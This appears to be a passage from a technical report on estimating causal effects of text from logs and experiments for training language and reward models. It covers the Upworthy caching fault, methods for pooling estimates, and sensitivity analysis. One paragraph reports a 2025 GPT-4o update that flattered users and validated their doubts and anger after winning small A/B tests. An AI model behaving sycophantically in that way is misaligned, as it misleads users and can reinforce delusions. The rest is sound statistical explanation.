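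Long lists of prompts raise the same difficulty. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce it by pooling prompts that lead to similar sentences. If the system picks uniformly among 1,000 prompts, records that match a policy that always uses one of them get a weight of 1,000. If 100 prompts produce nearly the same sentence, that kind of sentence has a probability of about 0.1 and a weight of about 10. The method performed well on their own benchmark of film descriptions, but it introduces bias if readers respond differently to sentences it treats as similar.

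### Why the system must store probabilities immediately

Nobody can reliably reconstruct the probability of showing a text later. The MSN system, for example, received a new model every five minutes, and other software kept updating its inputs. Editors also sometimes overrode its choice. If the log then pairs the editors' article with the probability of the system's article, the weight is wrong. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes a safer system, which records the choice and its probabilities together under an identifier that later links them to the outcome. The system should also wait equally long for every outcome, or texts that attract quick clicks will look better than they are.

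Language models add a further complication, because the same model can assign different probabilities to the same text. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model, so their correction needs the probability recorded when the model generated each token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small but can reach 1.0, the largest possible, for a few tokens. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one such token can make the whole text's weight badly wrong. Choosing from a short list of finished texts avoids the problem, as long as the log records the list and the probability of choosing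 each text.

### The fault in the Upworthy archive

A system can also fail to carry out its random choices. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy ran 32,487 tests, each comparing several combinations of headline and image for one story. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results in *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments*. The results cover more than 538 million assignments of browser sessions. Before publication, the team ran simulations, interviewed Upworthy's engineers and read the code that assigned the headlines.

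About two years later, another researcher noticed that some tests had groups of very unequal size. This symptom, called a sample ratio mismatch, is easy to test for. If 10,000 people each have an even chance of seeing either headline, a split of 5,050 to 4,950 is unremarkable. A split of 5,200 to 4,800 is four standard errors from an even split and would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

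The team traced the imbalance to the period from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. Matias recounts that the former engineers could not recall a relevant code change but suggested that the cause was the outside caching service, which stored copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache probably stored a page with one headline, served it to every visitor until the copy expired, and then did the same with another headline. The imbalance varied with the hour at which a test began, which supports this theory. Upworthy's own code still randomised correctly, so reading it could not have revealed the fault.

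With such a cache, the headline a visitor sees depends on when they visit. Upworthy's staff believed that the audience could change sharply when one article spread on social media. If a celebrity's fans arrive while the cache is serving headline A, their interests become a hidden confounder, as in an ordinary log.

Matias, Munger and colleagues issued a formal correction in 2024. They reported that the fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent, and advised researchers to leave them out of causal analyses. A column in the data now marks these tests. Seven research teams repeated their published analyses, and none of their findings changed materially. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, for example, had used 22,743 of the tests to show that negative words attract clicks, and the new results were nearly identical.

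Matias notes that a few thousand faulty tests could hardly overturn a finding from more than 25,000. The cache did not select headlines by their wording, so the fault probably did not favour any particular style. Its errors would tend to cancel in an average over thousands of tests. But the winner of a single faulty test could easily be wrong, which is a greater concern for a trainer who uses each test to label one headline as preferred.

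Those labels are noisy even in the sound tests. Each combination had about 3,600 assignments on average and a click rate of 1.5 per cent. By the formula above, a test of that size could reliably detect only a rise to about 2.3 per cent. Editors also watched the results as they came in and stopped tests when they felt they had seen enough, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

Mismatches are common elsewhere. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to the problem, cites mismatches in about 6 per cent of experiments at Microsoft and, formerly, about 10 per cent of one type of experiment at LinkedIn. Experimenters should therefore check group sizes routinely, but this is not sufficient, because a cache that served each headline for exactly half the visits would pass the check. Comparing the groups on characteristics from before the test can catch some of these cases. Jiang and colleagues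 compared Meta's advertisers in this way, on characteristics including their past click rates, and found no significant imbalance.

### What randomisation does not fix

An experiment measures the effect on the recorded outcome, which may not be the outcome the organisation cares about. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure precisely. Detecting the same relative change takes about 31 times as many views for an outcome that follows 0.1 per cent of views as for one that follows 3 per cent.

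The stand-in can be seriously misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Small A/B tests suggested that users liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing The New York Times, reports that users had returned more often with the version that won the tests. The tests may have measured that effect correctly, in which case a larger experiment would only have measured it more precisely. The remedy is to record better outcomes alongside the convenient one. MSN, for instance, checked that its gain in clicks did not come with a drop in how often people returned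 or how long they stayed.

Results may also not hold for other people or times. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts that Upworthy and other publishers widely used headlines that withheld a key detail, until Facebook changed its algorithm to show fewer of them. A model trained on tests from 2013 would learn what worked on that audience before other publishers adopted such headlines and Facebook changed its algorithm.

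Finally, randomising does not remove interference between listings. Suppose the word "bright" raises a listing's booking rate by 0.01, but only by drawing guests away from listings without the word, and their rate falls by 0.01. The experiment shows a difference of 0.02, but if every listing used the word, total bookings would not change. The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups of competing listings. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with a pricing experiment on Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*.

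Grouping reduces precision because listings in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026) discusses this trade-off for Airbnb's networks of hosts. With groups of 50 listings and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within a group, the number of listings needed in each arm of the experiment rises from about 5,800 to about 20,000, a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45.

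### Why experiments stay small

Randomising text means giving some people a version that may be worse. If each listing has 30 available nights, putting "affordable" in 5,800 titles loses their owners about 4,350 booked nights in total. The word would also be misleading on many luxury properties, so a platform could not honestly assign it to all of them. Randomising only among acceptable texts protects owners and guests but leaves the effects of the excluded texts unknown.

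The need for consent can also limit randomisation. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users in A/B tests do not consent and rarely know they are being tested. It considers the risk usually minimal but urges more care with sensitive topics and potentially manipulative messages, for which researchers may need to get informed consent or explain the test to users afterwards.

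People may also object to the experiment itself. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often approved of giving everyone either of two policies but disapproved of a randomised comparison between them. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that a statistical error produced this result in the seven scenarios they retested, and that people dislike an experiment no more than its worst option. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that a later team critical of the finding had reproduced it in a direct replication. On either view, a company has reason to expect complaints when one text looks clearly worse than the other, and such comparisons are often the most useful for training a reward model.

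## Combining a small experiment with a large log

A small experiment gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. The aim of combining it with a large confounded log, which alone gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity, is to reduce the noise without adding the log's bias.

### When averaging the two estimates helps

Suppose the platform randomises "affordable" across 1,000 listings and records whether each one gets a booking. The estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.030, which is larger than the true effect of −0.025. An estimate from a log of 100,000 listings has a standard error of only about 0.003. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

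combined estimate = w × log estimate + (1 − w) × experimental estimate

The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true effect, which equals the variance plus the squared bias. If B is the log's bias, and sL and sE are the standard errors of the log and the experiment, then

mean squared error = w² (B² + sL²) + (1 − w)² sE²

This is smallest when

w = sE² / (B² + sL² + sE²)

An analyst who assumes that B is zero gives the log 99 per cent of the weight. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) for logs with different biases. The last row uses the bias of the raw gap in the listings example.

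| Bias of the log | Experiment alone | Average that ignores the bias | Average with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.027 |
| 0.232 | 0.030 | 0.230 | 0.030 |

Ignoring the bias helps only if B² is less than sE² + sL², which here means a bias below about 0.030. Adjusting the log for price might bring the bias below this limit, but the raw log's bias is far above it.

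The best weight never gives a worse estimate than the experiment alone, but it depends on the size of the bias, which the analyst doesn't know. The obvious estimate of the bias is the difference between the log's result and the experiment's. As Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, this difference is at least as noisy as the experiment's result. In the example, a bias of 0.232 is nearly eight standard errors and easy to detect, but a bias of 0.03 is only one standard error and hard to distinguish from noise.

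No rule for combining the estimates can therefore beat the experiment alone at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues compared several rules in simulations. Their own rule replaces B² in the formula for the best weight with the squared difference between the two estimates. When the estimates had equal standard errors, this rule beat the experiment alone until the bias reached about two standard errors. Most of the rules did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, which was large enough to matter but still hard to detect. One rule pools the data unless a statistical test finds a difference, so it often pools when the test lacks the power to find one.

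Confidence intervals have a similar limit. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues, who showed that without prior evidence that the bias is small, no valid interval can improve on the experiment's by more than a constant factor, however large the log is.

Pooling is somewhat more attractive for a reward model, which estimates many effects at once. With three or more effects, some pooling rules have a lower total error than the experiment alone, whatever the biases in the log. But the error in the estimated effect of any particular word can still increase.

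### Causal preference optimisation

Causal preference optimisation, the training method that Lin and colleagues proposed, uses the experiment to estimate how well a new language model's texts would do. Training then adjusts the model to raise this estimate:

value ≈ (1/n) × sum over i of [Pnew(X_i) / Pexp(X_i)] × Y_i

Here X_i is a text from the experiment and Y_i is its rating. Pexp is the probability that the experiment would show that text, and Pnew is the probability that the new model would write it. The weights are the same as in off-policy evaluation.

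The doubly robust form adds an outcome model, g, which predicts a text's rating:

value ≈ (1/n) × sum over i of [Pnew(X_i) / Pexp(X_i)] × (Y_i − g(X_i)) + (1/m) × sum over j of [Pnew(X'_j) / P0(X'_j)] × g(X'_j)

The second sum uses the ratings that g predicts for m new texts written by a fixed language model with probabilities P0. Nobody has to rate these texts, so m can be very large. The trainer can fit g to a confounded log because the first sum uses the randomised ratings to correct g's errors.

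In the listings example, an outcome model trained on the log without prices would predict 0.461 for titles with "affordable" and 0.255 for the others. A large experiment would correct these values to 0.325 and 0.350, so training would discourage the word.

The outcome model is meant to reduce noise, and Lin and colleagues show that it does if m is much larger than n and g predicts ratings better than a constant would. A badly confounded g leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier. If g predicted the negative of every text's average rating, the errors to correct would be twice as large as the averages and would contribute four times as much to the variance as they would without g.

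### The test with reversed ratings

Lin and colleagues tried almost exactly this. Their data came from an experiment in which people read short texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated, from 0 to 100, how far the United States should support the protesters. They trained one outcome model on the true ratings and another on the ratings with their signs reversed, so that 60 became −60. They then used each outcome model to fine-tune a separate version of Llama 2 7B, an open language model. GPT-4 compared 600 pairs of texts from the two versions and judged which text in each pair was more convincing.

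| Training method | Version with true ratings preferred | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 54.6% | 50.6–58.6% |
| Doubly robust | 45.6% | 41.6–49.6% |
| Experiment alone | 50.5% | 46.5–54.5% |

The last method has no outcome model, so its row compares two separate runs of the same training. Reversing the ratings worsened the model that relied only on the outcome model but did not harm the doubly robust one, which is what the theory predicts about bias.

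However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. The doubly robust version did better with reversed ratings, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why. The theory gives no reason for a reversed outcome model to help, so the improvement may be due to chance differences between training runs. The confidence intervals account only for the limited number of pairs. The decline in the first row is about the same size as this improvement, so it may also be due to chance.

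Reversing every rating also left the first method within five points of an even split, so its outcome model probably had little influence to begin with. That model was a simple regression on categories of words, and the researchers describe these ratings as hard to predict. Even with true ratings, the version trained on the experiment alone beat the doubly robust one in 55.9 per cent of comparisons. For ratings of hate speech, which were easier to predict, the doubly robust version beat the outcome model alone in 56.0 per cent of 2,000 comparisons.

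Reversing ratings is also an extreme and unusual way to simulate confounding. It makes the outcome model wrong about everything, whereas confounding in a real log distorts the model's estimates for some features and leaves others nearly right. A small experiment may contain too few examples of the affected features to correct those estimates precisely.

GPT-4's judgments add uncertainty. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, human judges scored 0.17 with each other and 0.22 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but people barely agreed about which texts were convincing.

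A more basic difficulty is that overlap fails for whole texts, because Pexp is zero for every text outside the experiment. Lin and colleagues estimated Pexp with a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts, which also gives new texts some probability. But the guarantee against a bad outcome model requires the true Pexp, and an estimate may be wrong. The probability ratios are also unstable, and the researchers had to "stabilise" the rewards they reported to keep them within the range a computer can handle.

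### When users choose their own model

Jin and Syrgkanis avoid these ratios by running the language models again. Their design uses three sources of data to address the problem described earlier, in which people choose a model and then rate its answers.

- The log contains many ratings from users who chose their own model.
- The experiment contains a few ratings from users who received a model at random.
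- The replay runs each model again on stored contexts, such as articles to summarise, and saves what it writes. Nobody rates these outputs.

Let X be the context, A the model, M its output, Y the rating and U the user's hidden tastes. The aim is to find q(x, a), the average rating if everyone with context x received model a. The experiment supplies a scoring rule, r(x, m), which is the average rating of output m in context x among its participants. The main result is

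q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over outputs M that model a writes for context x

The proof has four steps.

1. The experiment assigns models at random, so the assigned model is unrelated to the user's tastes. The output depends only on the context, the model and the model's own randomness. The people who rate a given output therefore have the same mix of tastes as everyone else with that context, and r is free of self-selection.
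2. A user with given tastes would rate a given output in the same way inside and outside the experiment. The scoring rule therefore still applies if the platform gives everyone model a.
3. The replay produces the same range of outputs as the model would in ordinary use. Averaging r over the replayed outputs gives q(x, a).
4. The experiment's contexts are representative of those the platform cares about. Averaging q(x, a) over them gives the model's overall value.

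For example, half the readers of an article might prefer short summaries, rating a short one 0.9 and a long one 0.7, while the other half rate the short one 0.3 and the long one 0.6. In the experiment, the short summary averages 0.60 and the long one 0.65. In the log, 80 per cent of the ratings of each summary come from readers who prefer that length, so the short summary averages 0.78 and the long one 0.62. If one model writes the short summary 90 per cent of the time in the replay and another does so 20 per cent of the time, the experiment's averages give them values of 0.605 and 0.64. The second model is therefore better, but the log's averages would rank the first one higher.

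The proof also assumes that the model affects the rating only through its output. This assumption would fail if users saw the model's name and rated famous models higher. The proof covers only the models included in the experiment and the kinds of output that participants rated.

The formula uses no data from the log, so the result holds however confounded the log is. The log is useful because the experiment may contain only 20 or 100 ratings, too few to learn a scoring rule for text accurately. Adding the logged ratings can make the rule less noisy but can also bring back some of the bias, as in the weighted average above.

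### Which estimator works best

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scoring rule.

| Estimator | Use of the log | Use of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | Fits the scoring rule |
| Log only | Fits the scoring rule | None |
| Representation | Learns a short summary of each output from extra labels, such as patch size | Fits the scoring rule to that summary |
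| Grounded correction | Makes a first prediction | Learns a correction to it |
| Pooled | Supplies ratings for a joint fit | Supplies ratings and decides how much the log should count |
| Pooled residual | Makes a first prediction and helps fit what remains | Helps fit what remains and decides how much the log should count |

They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model falls short of the best one for each context. In simulations with known true ratings, they varied the size of both data sets and how much hidden tastes determined the choice of model.

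| Logged ratings | Randomised ratings | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | No consistent winner |
| 20,000 | 20 | Pooled at all six levels of confounding |
| 2,000 | 100 | Pooled when confounding was weaker, log only when it was stronger |
| 20,000 | 100 | Experiment only at five of six levels |

As expected, the log helped most when randomised ratings were scarce. The log-only estimator's success under strong confounding is harder to explain. The experiment-only estimator does not use the log, so its regret is the same in the last two rows. The log-only estimator had lower regret than the experiment-only estimator with 2,000 logged ratings but higher regret with 20,000, so it must have become worse as the log grew. More data cannot remove confounding, but there is no clear reason why it would make the estimator worse. The differences in regret were at most about 0.002, and some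 of the wins were probably due to chance.

The researchers also tested the estimators on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems, with a language model scoring the summaries. The pooled estimator had the best average rank across 48 settings. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomised ones, its regret was 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. But the log-only estimator also had a regret of 0.0128 in both cases, so confounding seems to have caused little error in this benchmark. The simulated users differed only in how much weight they gave to four qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, so a system that was best for one type of user was probably good for the others too.

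In a third test, on software patches, the best estimator depended on what determined the rating. The representation estimator did well when the rating depended mainly on a patch's size and focus, which the estimator's summary captured. The log-only and pooled estimators did better when the rating depended mainly on whether the patch fixed the problem. A trainer should therefore check that a summary learned from the log contains what the final rating depends on.

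Correcting the models' estimated average scores with the doubly robust formula did not always make them more accurate either. With 800 randomised ratings of summaries, the correction reduced the log-only estimator's typical error from 0.048 to 0.031, but with only 100 it was so noisy that it raised the experiment-only estimator's error from 0.109 to 0.250.

Both benchmarks used real outputs, but the researchers sampled the logs and the experiments from the same stored collection. The results therefore do not show how the estimators would perform with real users' choices. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any decision with a live randomised test.

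### Why the proof fails for conversations

In a longer conversation, a user's replies shape the output. Someone who likes short summaries may ask twice for a shorter version and then rate the result highly. Even in a randomised experiment, the ratings of short final summaries would then come mostly from people who like them. The first step of the proof then fails, because the scoring rule again mixes the quality of a text with the tastes of the people who obtained it.

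Replaying a stored conversation with a different model also fails. The stored replies were written to the original model, and the user might have answered the other model differently, so the replay would not show what the second conversation would have been like.

The experiment remains valid by itself. The platform still assigns models to users at random, so it can compare the average ratings of whole conversations. It needs enough randomised conversations to do this without the replay.

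### Learning from many past experiments

An organisation that has run hundreds of experiments can use them to learn how its logged figures usually relate to causal effects. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023, revised 2026), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer do this for advertising on Meta's platforms, using data that include the experiments from their earlier test of adjustment.

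1. For each experiment, calculate how many extra conversions, such as purchases or page visits, the ads caused per dollar. A randomly chosen control group that could not see the ads makes this possible.
2. Collect figures that are also available for campaigns without a control group, such as the budget, the audience's conversion rate and the number of last-click conversions. A last-click conversion is one that follows a click on the ad within a fixed period, such as seven days.
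3. Train a model to predict the causal effect from these figures.
4. Apply the model to campaigns that had no experiment.

An ordinary causal analysis could not validly control for last-click conversions because, like page views in the listings example, they result from what is being tested. They are also confounded, because people who already intend to buy are more likely to click.

Neither problem matters here, because the experiments have already measured the effects against control groups. The model only has to learn which figures go with large effects and which with small ones. In e-commerce, for example, each additional last-click conversion went with about 0.76 additional conversions caused by the ads, compared with only 0.48 in travel. A model trained on the experiments can discount the travel figures more heavily. The confounding is useful as long as it follows the same pattern in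 new campaigns.

The data came from 998 large experiments run between November 2019 and March 2020. Many measured several outcomes, and the paper's total of 2,226 experiments counts each outcome separately. R squared measures accuracy and is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as the overall average, and negative for worse ones.

| Information used | R squared on new data |
|---|---|
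| Last-click conversions taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Campaign settings | 0.35 |
| Settings and the audience's conversion rate | 0.46 |
| The above and last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| All available figures | 0.88 |

The comparison of 0.88 with 0.19 exaggerates how uninformative last-click conversions are. They ranked campaigns well (their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.89) but overstated the average effect by a third. Much of the model's improvement therefore comes from correcting their scale, which also helps explain why its advantage is smaller for decisions. If a manager keeps only campaigns whose effect per dollar exceeds some threshold, decisions based on the model differ from those based on the experiment for 8 to 12 per cent of campaigns, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for decisions based on last-click conversions.

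The figure of 0.88 may be somewhat too high. The audience's conversion rate is both an input to the model and part of the measured effect, so chance errors in it could make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Gordon and colleagues argue that this matters little because the median experiment included 7.4 million people. Different outcomes from the same experiment could also be split between the training and test data. Testing on advertisers absent from the training data avoids this second problem, and it gave an R squared of 0.72.

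Accuracy fell further when new campaigns differed more from the old ones. A model trained on 2019 campaigns had an R squared of 0.60 for 2020 campaigns, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on other 2020 campaigns. A model trained only on medium and large advertisers had an R squared of 0.30 for small ones, although there were just 55 observations of small advertisers. An organisation using this method would need to keep running experiments. Ideally it would select the campaigns itself, because advertisers who volunteer may differ from the rest.

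The method is also limited for training a language model because a reward model has to score titles that nobody has seen. These have no clicks or bookings, so most of the useful figures are missing. With campaign settings alone, R squared was only 0.35. The method is better suited to correcting the outcomes of texts that have already run, which a trainer could then use in place of the raw ones.

Even that would require new experiments, because Meta's experiments compared seeing an ad with not seeing it, rather than one wording with another. The number needed could be large. R squared was 0.37 with 50 training experiments, and it took 400 to reach 0.72.

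## Estimating how much hidden bias could remain

When a log omits an important factor, contains no usable instrument, and comes from a service where nobody can run an experiment, the data cannot determine the effect of a wording. An analyst can still calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. This calculation is called sensitivity analysis.

The approach goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a trait could explain the whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. By the same reasoning, the trait would have to raise the risk of lung cancer at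 least ninefold. Nobody knew of such a trait, so Fisher's explanation looked implausible even without an experiment.

### Tipping points for small effects

For a difference between two averages, the omitted-variable formula leads to a similar rule. A hidden yes-or-no factor can explain the whole gap if

(its effect on the outcome) × (its difference in frequency between the two groups) ≥ gap

Price does so in the listings example, where the product is 0.30 × 0.71 = 0.21 and the raw gap is 0.207.

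The effect after adjusting for price, −0.025, is much easier to overturn. Owners of shabby properties may tend to write "affordable" whatever the price. If shabbiness lowers the booking rate by 0.10 and is 25 percentage points more common among listings with the word, it accounts for the whole −0.025 (0.10 × 0.25), and the word itself has no effect. If shabbiness lowers the rate by 0.20 instead, the word itself raises the rate by 0.025.

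The effects of wording are usually small, so modest hidden factors can often explain them. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied how patterns in training text affect the way BERT completes factual sentences. They estimated an effect of about 3 percentage points when BERT had seen the exact sentence in training, and 18.5 points when an answer was the one that appears most often with the subject. They call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of such studies and leave sensitivity analysis to future work. By the rule above, a hidden factor with an effect of 0.10 and a frequency difference of 0.30 could explain the smaller estimate. Explaining the larger one would require, for example, an effect of 0.50 and a frequency difference of 0.38.

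### Measuring robustness

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, expresses the tipping point as a ratio. If RR is the higher outcome rate divided by the lower one, then

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A hidden factor could explain the result if its associations with the text feature and the outcome are both ratios of at least E, the E-value, but not if both are weaker. A ninefold risk has an E-value of 17.5. The adjusted rates of 0.350 and 0.325 have an E-value of only 1.36. A 6.7 per cent rise in clicks, the size of AdLlama's gain, would have an E-value of 1.33 if it came from a log.

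The main criticism of the E-value is that it only restates the size of the result. Two logs with the same ratio have the same E-value, even if one records far more of the likely confounders. Readers can also easily mistake it for a minimum that each association must meet separately. The raw gap in the listings has an E-value of 3.0, but among listings without the word, cheap properties are booked at only 2.5 times the rate of luxury ones. Price can still explain the gap because cheap properties are 4.9 times as common among listings with the word as among those without it.

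*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) evaluates language models on computing E-values, interpreting them and suggesting possible hidden confounders. The suggestions may be the most useful part, because calculating an E-value takes one line.

Paul Rosenbaum's bounds use a number, Γ (gamma), to limit how strongly a hidden factor can affect which text appears. Γ is the largest allowed ratio between the odds of treatment for any two units with the same recorded circumstances (Kallus and Zhou, 2018, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*). In the example, the treatment is having the word in the title, so Γ = 2 means that one owner's odds of using the word could be up to twice another's. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

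Suppose an analyst pairs 100 luxury listings that contain the word with 100 similar listings that don't, and the listing without the word does better in 65 pairs. If the word has no effect, a hidden factor could raise the chance that the listing without it does better in any given pair from one half to as much as Γ / (1 + Γ).

| Γ | Highest probability of 65 or more such pairs by chance |
|---|---|
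| 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 |

The finding therefore stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.3. Preference data can be even more sensitive to hidden bias. In the Monday experiment, a Γ of 1.08 would be enough to make the split of 958 to 887 the expected result.

The usual objection is that these bounds are too pessimistic, because the worst case requires a hidden factor that almost perfectly predicts which listing in each pair will do better. Kallus and Zhou also point out that allowing for the worst case in every unit may be excessive when the concern is a few exceptional cases.

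It is hard to judge whether a Γ of 1.3 or an E-value of 1.36 is plausible. Benchmarking addresses this by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's version, published in 2020, uses the formula

size of bias = √(R_Y × R_T / (1 − R_T)) × s_Y / s_T

The hidden factor explains a share R_T of the variation that remains in the text feature after adjustment for the recorded factors, and s_T is the standard deviation of that remaining variation. R_Y and s_Y are the same quantities for the outcome, after adjustment for both the recorded factors and the text feature.

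In the listings example, the regression that adjusts for price gives an effect of −0.018. If each listing either gets a booking or does not, s_Y is about 0.45 and s_T about 0.35. A hidden factor would cancel the effect if it explained 1.4 per cent of the remaining variation in both the use of the word and bookings. Price explains 49 per cent of the variation in the use of the word and 6 per cent of the variation in bookings that the word leaves unexplained. A factor that explained a tenth as much as price in each case would create a bias of 0.022, which is larger than the estimated effect.

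Benchmarks can be badly misleading when the recorded factors are weaker than the hidden ones. If the platform had recorded the season but not the price, benchmarking against season could have made the likely bias look small.

### Choosing the best policy in the worst case

To decide what its model should write, a platform can use Kallus and Zhou's method, which chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline, such as current practice.

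1. Estimate each text's propensity from the recorded circumstances, and let w be one over that propensity.
2. Choose a limit, Γ, on how far hidden factors could change the odds of the text. The true weight then lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).
3. For each policy, find the weights within those ranges that make it look worst compared with the baseline.
4. Choose the policy that does best under its own worst-case weights.

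This Γ compares the true odds of a text with the odds estimated from recorded factors, so it differs slightly from Rosenbaum's.

Suppose a template now puts "affordable" in every luxury title, and the platform wants to use its older log to decide whether to remove the word. A luxury listing with the word has a weight of 10. With Γ = 1.2, its true weight could be between 8.5 and 11.8. The worst case for removing the word gives the highest possible weights to listings that got bookings with it and to listings that got none without it.

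| Γ | Highest possible rate with the word | Lowest possible rate without it | Worst-case gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.200 | +0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.173 | 0.197 | +0.024 |
| 1.2 | 0.197 | 0.194 | −0.003 |
| 1.5 | 0.268 | 0.187 | −0.081 |

The method removes the word from the template if Γ is below about 1.19 and otherwise leaves the template unchanged. If the template had left the word out, the method would leave it out at every Γ. A large allowance for hidden bias therefore makes the method keep current practice, whether or not that practice is good.

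Maximising the worst-case booking rate itself can lead to a different choice. At Γ = 1.5, the lowest possible rate is 0.187 without the word and 0.079 with it, so removing the word is the better choice by this criterion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that the two criteria agree when there is no hidden confounding.

Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the log grows. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) later introduced a more precise estimator of the worst-case bound. This estimator performed best in the paper's experiments as confounding increased.

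For a language model, the natural baseline is the starting model. A KL penalty discourages every change from that model, while the worst-case rule blocks only changes whose apparent benefit could be due to hidden confounding. But weights for whole texts are unstable, so the method works better for choosing among a few templates or text features. A trainer could also use the worst-case gains as scores, which at Γ = 1.1 would reduce the penalty for "affordable" in a luxury title from 0.05 to 0.024.

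### What caution costs

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy in both an observational study and a randomised trial. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less coronary heart disease. In the trial, treated women had so much more heart disease that researchers stopped that arm early.

Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an invented bonus for treatment, which they varied from 0.5 to 1.5. When the bonus was small, ordinary methods did harm by treating too many women, and the worst-case method avoided this by treating almost nobody. With a bonus between about 0.7 and 1, ordinary methods still did harm, but the worst-case method improved outcomes somewhat at moderate values of Γ.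 When the bonus was larger, treatment helped most women, and the worst-case method did worse than the ordinary ones because it was too cautious.

The test is unusually informative because the confounding was real and the results could be checked against a trial. But which method did best depended on the size of the invented bonus, and a platform's operators couldn't tell from a log alone which situation they were in.

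Kallus and Zhou suggest choosing Γ by dropping each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age had a larger effect. They then compared policies trained with different values of Γ. A policy trained at 1.05 could do serious harm if the true value was 1.1 to 1.2, while one trained at 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was weaker. But a factor of 0.8 corresponds to a Γ of 1.25, so even the second policy did not quite cover the range of changes found for most variables.

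With no limit on Γ, the data narrow down the effect very little. In the log without prices, 45 per cent of listings have the word in their titles, and these book at a rate of 0.461. The other 55 per cent could have booked at any rate from 0 to 1 with the word, so the average booking rate if every title had it lies between 0.21 and 0.76. By the same reasoning, the average if no title had it lies between 0.14 and 0.59. The effect could therefore be anything from −0.38 to +0.62.

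### Reinforcement learning from confounded logs

Even such wide bounds can be useful if live training is possible later. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used logs from simulated robots whose controllers had sensors that the new learner lacked. For each situation, they estimated an upper bound on the reward the learner could achieve by assuming that actions missing from the log might have earned the highest possible reward. During live training, the learner received a bonus for moving towards situations with high bounds. A poor bound can slow learning, but the bonus does not change which policy is best.

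Across 18 settings, the learner with the bonus had an average score 1.29 times that of a learner without it, and the median was 1.09 times. A learner with memory had a higher average, 1.93, but a median of only 0.89, because it did extremely well in some settings and failed in others. The bonus gave no benefit when the researchers hid all four of one robot's joint and torso angles. A platform could use similar bounds to decide which texts to test first, but it would still need to run the tests.

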